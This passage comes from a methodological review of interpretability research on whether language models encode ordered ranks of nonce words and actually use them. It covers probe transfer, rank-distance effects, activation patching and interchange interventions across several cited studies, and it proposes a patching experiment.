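$$(1-s)\,r_A + s\,r_B, \qquad s = \frac{10a^2}{1+10a^2}$$

The 10 is the sum of the squared differences between the five ranks and their average, 3. The two assignments below have a correlation of zero.

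| Word | Rank in A | Rank in B | Predicted for B, a = 0 | Predicted, a = 0.2 | Predicted, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glorp | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.86 | 3.73 |
| mivvet | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.09 |
| sarnu | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| pelkod | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.29 | 4.91 |
| dufra | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.14 | 2.27 |
| Correlation with B | | | 0 | 0.37 | 0.995 |

All three probes fit assignment A perfectly, but only the one with a strong rank signal gets the order in B right. With a = 0, the model has no representation of rank, and the probe repeats the order from A.

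With a = 0.2, the hidden states contain the stated rank, but the probe relies mostly on word identity because that takes smaller weights. Poor transfer after training on a single assignment is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an order. Training on A and B together solves this problem in the example. The same word has two different ranks, so a probe can fit both assignments exactly only by ignoring identity and reading **u**. If a = 0, no probe can fit both. Geerts and colleagues applied the same principle by training small transformers with new random ranks in every sequence, so the networks could not store a rank for each image.

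Real hidden states also vary with other details of the prompt, which gives the probe more to memorise. With 17 words, the probe can still fit up to 241 training assignments perfectly, since 17 × 241 = 4,097. The test assignments must therefore be absent from training, however many assignments the researcher uses. There should also be many test assignments, because the correlation between two random orders of 17 words has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a probe that uses only word identity could transfer moderately well to one of them by luck.

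Reversing the assigned order is a useful check on the probe, although it adds nothing in RSA. A probe that reads only word identity will give predictions that correlate at −1 with the reversed order, while one that reads the stated rank will predict that order correctly.

In a related test, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) took the main direction of variation in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B's hidden representations of random-word lists, then used it to read temporal order in five other documents. A direction that works on different words can't depend on a memorised rank for each word. But that study tested order of appearance in the text, not a stated rank.

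## Testing whether the model uses the order

If a probe correctly decodes the stated rank on new assignments, the order is available in the hidden states, but later layers may not use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the model's response and "inert" if it can be decoded but plays no such role.

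The easiest way to test whether the model uses the order is to ask it to compare the nonce words. The researcher can then check whether the model's confidence grows with the difference in rank. A model can pass both tests without using the arrangement of its hidden states, so the strongest test is to change those states and check whether the answers change too.

### Comparison questions

After the preamble, the researcher asks a question such as "Which is larger, sarnu or pelkod?" Each pair should appear in both orders, to cancel any bias towards one answer position. The model should also answer without writing out its reasoning, which would give it another way to work out the order. Russin and colleagues got direct answers by asking whether a statement such as "A > B" was true or false and comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

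Correct answers are weak evidence that the model uses the order of the nonce words' hidden states. If the preamble contains "Sarnu is 3" and "Pelkod is 4", the model can retrieve the two numerals and compare them, however those hidden states are arranged.

A model can also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the order. In the Weber's law study, Cacioli found that Llama and Mistral arranged durations and distances on a logarithmic scale but scored only 47 to 50% when comparing them, where chance is 50%. Cacioli interpreted this as geometry without competence. But the items came in mixed units, so a model also had to convert between, say, days and years. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but didn't run it.

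The wording of the question matters too. Mistral scored 50.0% on plain digit comparisons in one part of that study but was almost always right in the digit-boundary study. A researcher should therefore try the question on numerals first, because if the model fails there, its failure on nonce words is uninformative.

### Confidence and distance in rank

Russin and colleagues treated better performance on distant pairs as the sign that a model was reading ranks from a line. Accuracy can't show this difference once it is near 100%, so researchers measure confidence as the gap between the two answers' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities). In the small transformers that Singh trained on adjacent comparisons, confidence grew with rank distance even when accuracy had reached its ceiling. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same pattern for comparisons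 of animal sizes and numbers, but not for the order of months or letters.

For new orders, most of the models that Russin and colleagues tested performed worse as the distance between items increased. Where performance does improve with distance, list position or numerals in the preamble could still be the cause.

Even a model that has learned only the two end words will seem to have a line. Suppose it knows which of 17 words is lowest and which is highest, and guesses on every other pair:

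| Distance in rank | Pairs | Pairs with an end word | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 56% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 61% |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| 14 | 3 | 2 | 83% |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

This is a realistic risk, since Geerts and colleagues found that even a network that had learned the whole order was more accurate on pairs with an end item. The remedy is to leave the end words out of the questions. Russin and colleagues gave the models 11 items and analysed only the middle seven.

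Cacioli used the logit gap to measure confidence at the digit boundary. For pairs with the same log distance, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average logit gap of 8.39 when the numbers were on opposite sides of 10 and 7.77 when they were on the same side. Five of the six models showed a significant difference. Cacioli concludes that the jump in the geometry affects the output, but a model could also get the extra confidence directly from the rule that a number with more digits is larger. The difference was also not significant at the smallest distances, where a constant jump should matter most because it makes up more of the total distance.

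### Arrangements that models encode but rarely use

Lepori and colleagues tested more directly whether models use an arrangement they have learned. They taught models the arrangement through neighbouring words, as Park and colleagues had done, then set tasks that depended on it. The arrangements were lines of 16 or 25 common words and grids of 4 by 4 or 5 by 5. The open-weight models were Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Their hidden states generally came to match the arrangements as the prompt grew longer.

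The first task was to name a valid next word in the sequence. In the prefilled condition, the sequence formed the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the sequence was in the user's message, and the model answered several formatting tokens later. Across 1,000 assignments of words to positions, the models did well in the prefilled condition and poorly in the instruction condition. Yet the hidden states showed the arrangement slightly more clearly in the instruction condition. Prompts of 1,500 steps didn't close the performance gap.

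This is good evidence that a model may not use a geometry even when it is clear. It doesn't show that the models used the geometry in the prefilled condition, where the last token is the current word of the sequence, so an induction circuit could answer by copying. In the instruction condition, formatting tokens interrupt this copying.

In the second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt gave the sequence and then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two places below it on the grid. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. All four models did poorly. Their best scores, about 40%, were for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4-by-4 grid.

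Even 40% is not far above what a model could score by guessing. For a one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour that the model has already seen beside the test word, and guessing among those neighbours would score 33% on that grid and 52 to 53% on the lines. The two-step rule allows a different shortcut. It has only eight valid pairs on a 4-by-4 grid, and each of the 16 words appears in exactly one of them. If the prompt shows six different pairs, four words remain, including the test word. A model that picks one of the other three at random is right a third of the time without using the grid.

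Models performed much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Some then exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so learning the rule from examples was not their main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' hidden states reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the original sequence. An ordering experiment should therefore measure the nonce words in both the carrier sentences and the comparison questions, because an arrangement that fades before the question can't help the model answer it.

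They also tested four models that reason in writing: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored at ceiling when given the coordinates. Hints about the grid's shape improved scores but didn't make them perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with written reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning.

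These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In 2026, GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, but those prompts printed the order, which makes them closer to the condition with stated coordinates. Most nonce-word preambles also state the order, so a capable model should often answer correctly. It is harder to tell whether the model relies on the geometry or looks the answer up in the text.

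### Changing the hidden states

An intervention can separate these possibilities. Russin and colleagues estimated a rank direction for US states by population in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and erased it at every mention of a state. The model became less accurate when it had to rely on its learned knowledge of the order, but not when it first reasoned in writing about an order given in the prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads that attend to the prompt during reasoning produced the opposite pattern. The study used random directions and random heads as controls.

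This is strong evidence that the model uses a learned rank direction. It doesn't show whether the model does so for nonce words, because the erased direction encoded the familiar order, not the one stated in the prompt.

Cacioli's patching experiment in the digit-boundary study used only Llama-3-8B-Instruct and real numbers. The study's probe for one-digit and two-digit numbers supplied a weight vector **w** at each layer. Cacioli then added a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model compared two numbers:

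$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \alpha = 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75 \text{ or } 1$$

Ten random directions of the same length served as controls. The next table gives the size of the change in the model's confidence.

| Layer | Change, category direction | Change, random directions | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
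| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The effect was about 35 times smaller at layer 16 than at layer 5, even though the geometry is stronger at layer 16. (Cacioli reports a drop of about 60-fold, but that figure matches layer 27.) The patch raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8. Cacioli concludes that the layers where the geometry is clearest are not the ones where the model uses it.

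That conclusion is too strong, partly because of the size of the patch. Hidden states usually grow from layer to layer. If they double in size, a lightly regularised probe needs weights only half as large to make the same predictions. The patch is then half as long and acts on hidden states twice as large, so its relative size falls to a quarter. A smaller effect at later layers is therefore likely even if the model relies on the direction equally throughout. The effect of the random directions shrank too, which fits this explanation. Dividing the category direction's effect by that of a random direction corrects for some of the shrinkage, and these ratios fall much less than the raw effects. At layer 23, the ratio was still 34.

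Cacioli also doesn't specify which tokens received the patch. If both numbers in a question received it, both would shift by the same amount, and a model that compares their positions might give the same answer as before. And the direction marks digit count instead of rank, so even a large effect would not show that the model uses the order of the numbers.

The Weber's law study ran a similar test with a direction for magnitude. In Llama, that direction had 4.07 times the effect of random directions at layer 5 but only 1.22 times at layer 23. In Mistral, the ratio fell much less, from 2.85 at layer 13 to 2.29 at layer 22.

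Cacioli acknowledges that patching one linear direction tests whether changing it is enough to alter the answer, not whether the answer depends on magnitude information at that layer. The model could use magnitude information from several directions together or in a nonlinear way. Late-layer geometry might also serve another purpose, such as predicting which numbers come next in a text. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use magnitude information at that layer, even for the task tested.

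### Seven days or a continuous ring

A model might use an ordered arrangement without treating it as a continuous scale. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta and colleagues tested this with the weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They drew a smooth curve through the centroids of the seven days and checked whether the points between the days had any meaning in the models.

The sensitivity test moved a weekday's hidden state around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect near the end of the model. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. A small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, sensitivity was only 12% higher between days in Llama and 1% higher in GPT-2 XL, so the pattern is mostly specific to movement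 along the ring. Earlier work found smooth changes, but it moved the hidden states at layer 28, close to the output.

Positions between two days on the ring could represent time of day, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. But putting a time before the day in the prompt shifted the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues also moved "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a separate early–late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model uses information about time but doesn't get it from the ring.

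Gupta and colleagues also looked for natural text that filled the gaps. They analysed 32,799 web-page excerpts that each ended in a weekday, and found that the hidden states for each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average hidden state of the seven versions, which removes any shift common to all the days. The typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters, so the surrounding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

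Together, the three tests are good evidence against a continuous weekday scale in Llama, the model used for the time and text tests. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

The ranks of nonce words are discrete too. An ordered line of 17 centroids is evidence that the model represents an order, but calling the line a scale implies that the points between centroids are also meaningful. A researcher could test this by adding a new word to the preamble, described as "between sarnu and pelkod". If the model represents a scale, the new word's hidden state should lie between theirs, and moving another word's hidden state to that point should make the model treat that word as larger than sarnu and smaller than pelkod.

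### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

A model can also represent items in a clear arrangement but solve a closely related problem without using it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving halfway around.

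Feucht and colleagues established this with interchange interventions, which copy part of a hidden state from one prompt into another. They first trained a search procedure to find the few directions, usually 8 or 16, that carried the relevant information. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a months question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct). The copied information distinguished sums of 3 and 15, which a position on a 12-month circle would not, because both correspond to March.

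The model does the addition at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The circle for the answer appears reliably at that token only at layers 22 to 25. Setting the output of 28 neurons at layer 18 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, and the model used largely the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

These results are much stronger evidence against use than one failed patch, because they show what the model does instead. But they apply only to the addition step in one model. The circle at the word "August" might still help the model retrieve the number 8, and the later circle might help it convert the sum to the name of a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues didn't study. They also didn't study questions such as how many months separate July from September, for which a circle could be useful.

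### Patching the rank of one nonce word

The same method would suit nonce words, which Cacioli never patched. The experiment needs two prompts with the same 17 words and the same rank statements in the same shuffled sequence. "Sarnu" has rank 5 in the first prompt and rank 12 in the second, where it has traded ranks with one other word. The researcher asks the first prompt's comparison questions but replaces the rank information in the hidden state of "sarnu" with that from the second:

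$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{5} + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_{12} - \mathbf{h}_{5})$$

The columns of **R** are the directions that carry rank, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others. The researcher estimates them from other assignments. They should come from nonce words, not from numerals, because Singh found nearly unrelated rank directions for digits, months and sizes in Qwen2.5-1.5B. (With only ten digits and twelve months, probes might find unrelated directions even if the model shared one.)

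If the model uses these directions, only some of its answers should change:

| Words compared | Answer before the patch | Answer if the model uses the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarnu and a word of rank 1 to 4 | Sarnu is larger | Sarnu is larger |
| Sarnu and a word of rank 6 to 11 | The other word is larger | Sarnu is larger |
| Sarnu and a word of rank 13 to 17 | The other word is larger | The other word is larger |
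| Two other words | The higher-ranked word is larger | No change |

The researcher leaves out the comparison with the word of rank 12 because it is a tie. A patch that only confuses the model or makes it favour "sarnu" would not produce this pattern.

Moving the hidden state the same distance in random directions is a necessary control but a weak one, because most directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have little effect on any given answer. A stronger control is to move it the same distance along directions that separate the words by some other property, such as spelling.

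The researcher should also replace the entire hidden state of "sarnu". If that leaves the answers unchanged, the model isn't getting the rank from that token and layer, and the failure of the smaller patch isn't evidence about whether **R** captures the right directions. If the full replacement works and the smaller patch doesn't, the information is probably in directions that **R** doesn't capture. Running both patches at every layer would avoid relying on the layer with the clearest geometry.

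A successful patch would show that changing the rank information is enough to change the comparison. To test whether the model needs that information, the researcher would erase the same directions at every mention of the words. Correct answers after erasure would mean that the model can compare the words another way, such as by looking up the numerals in the preamble. The patch might also transfer a retrieved numeral, such as "12", instead of a more general rank, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with a preamble that contains only comparisons.
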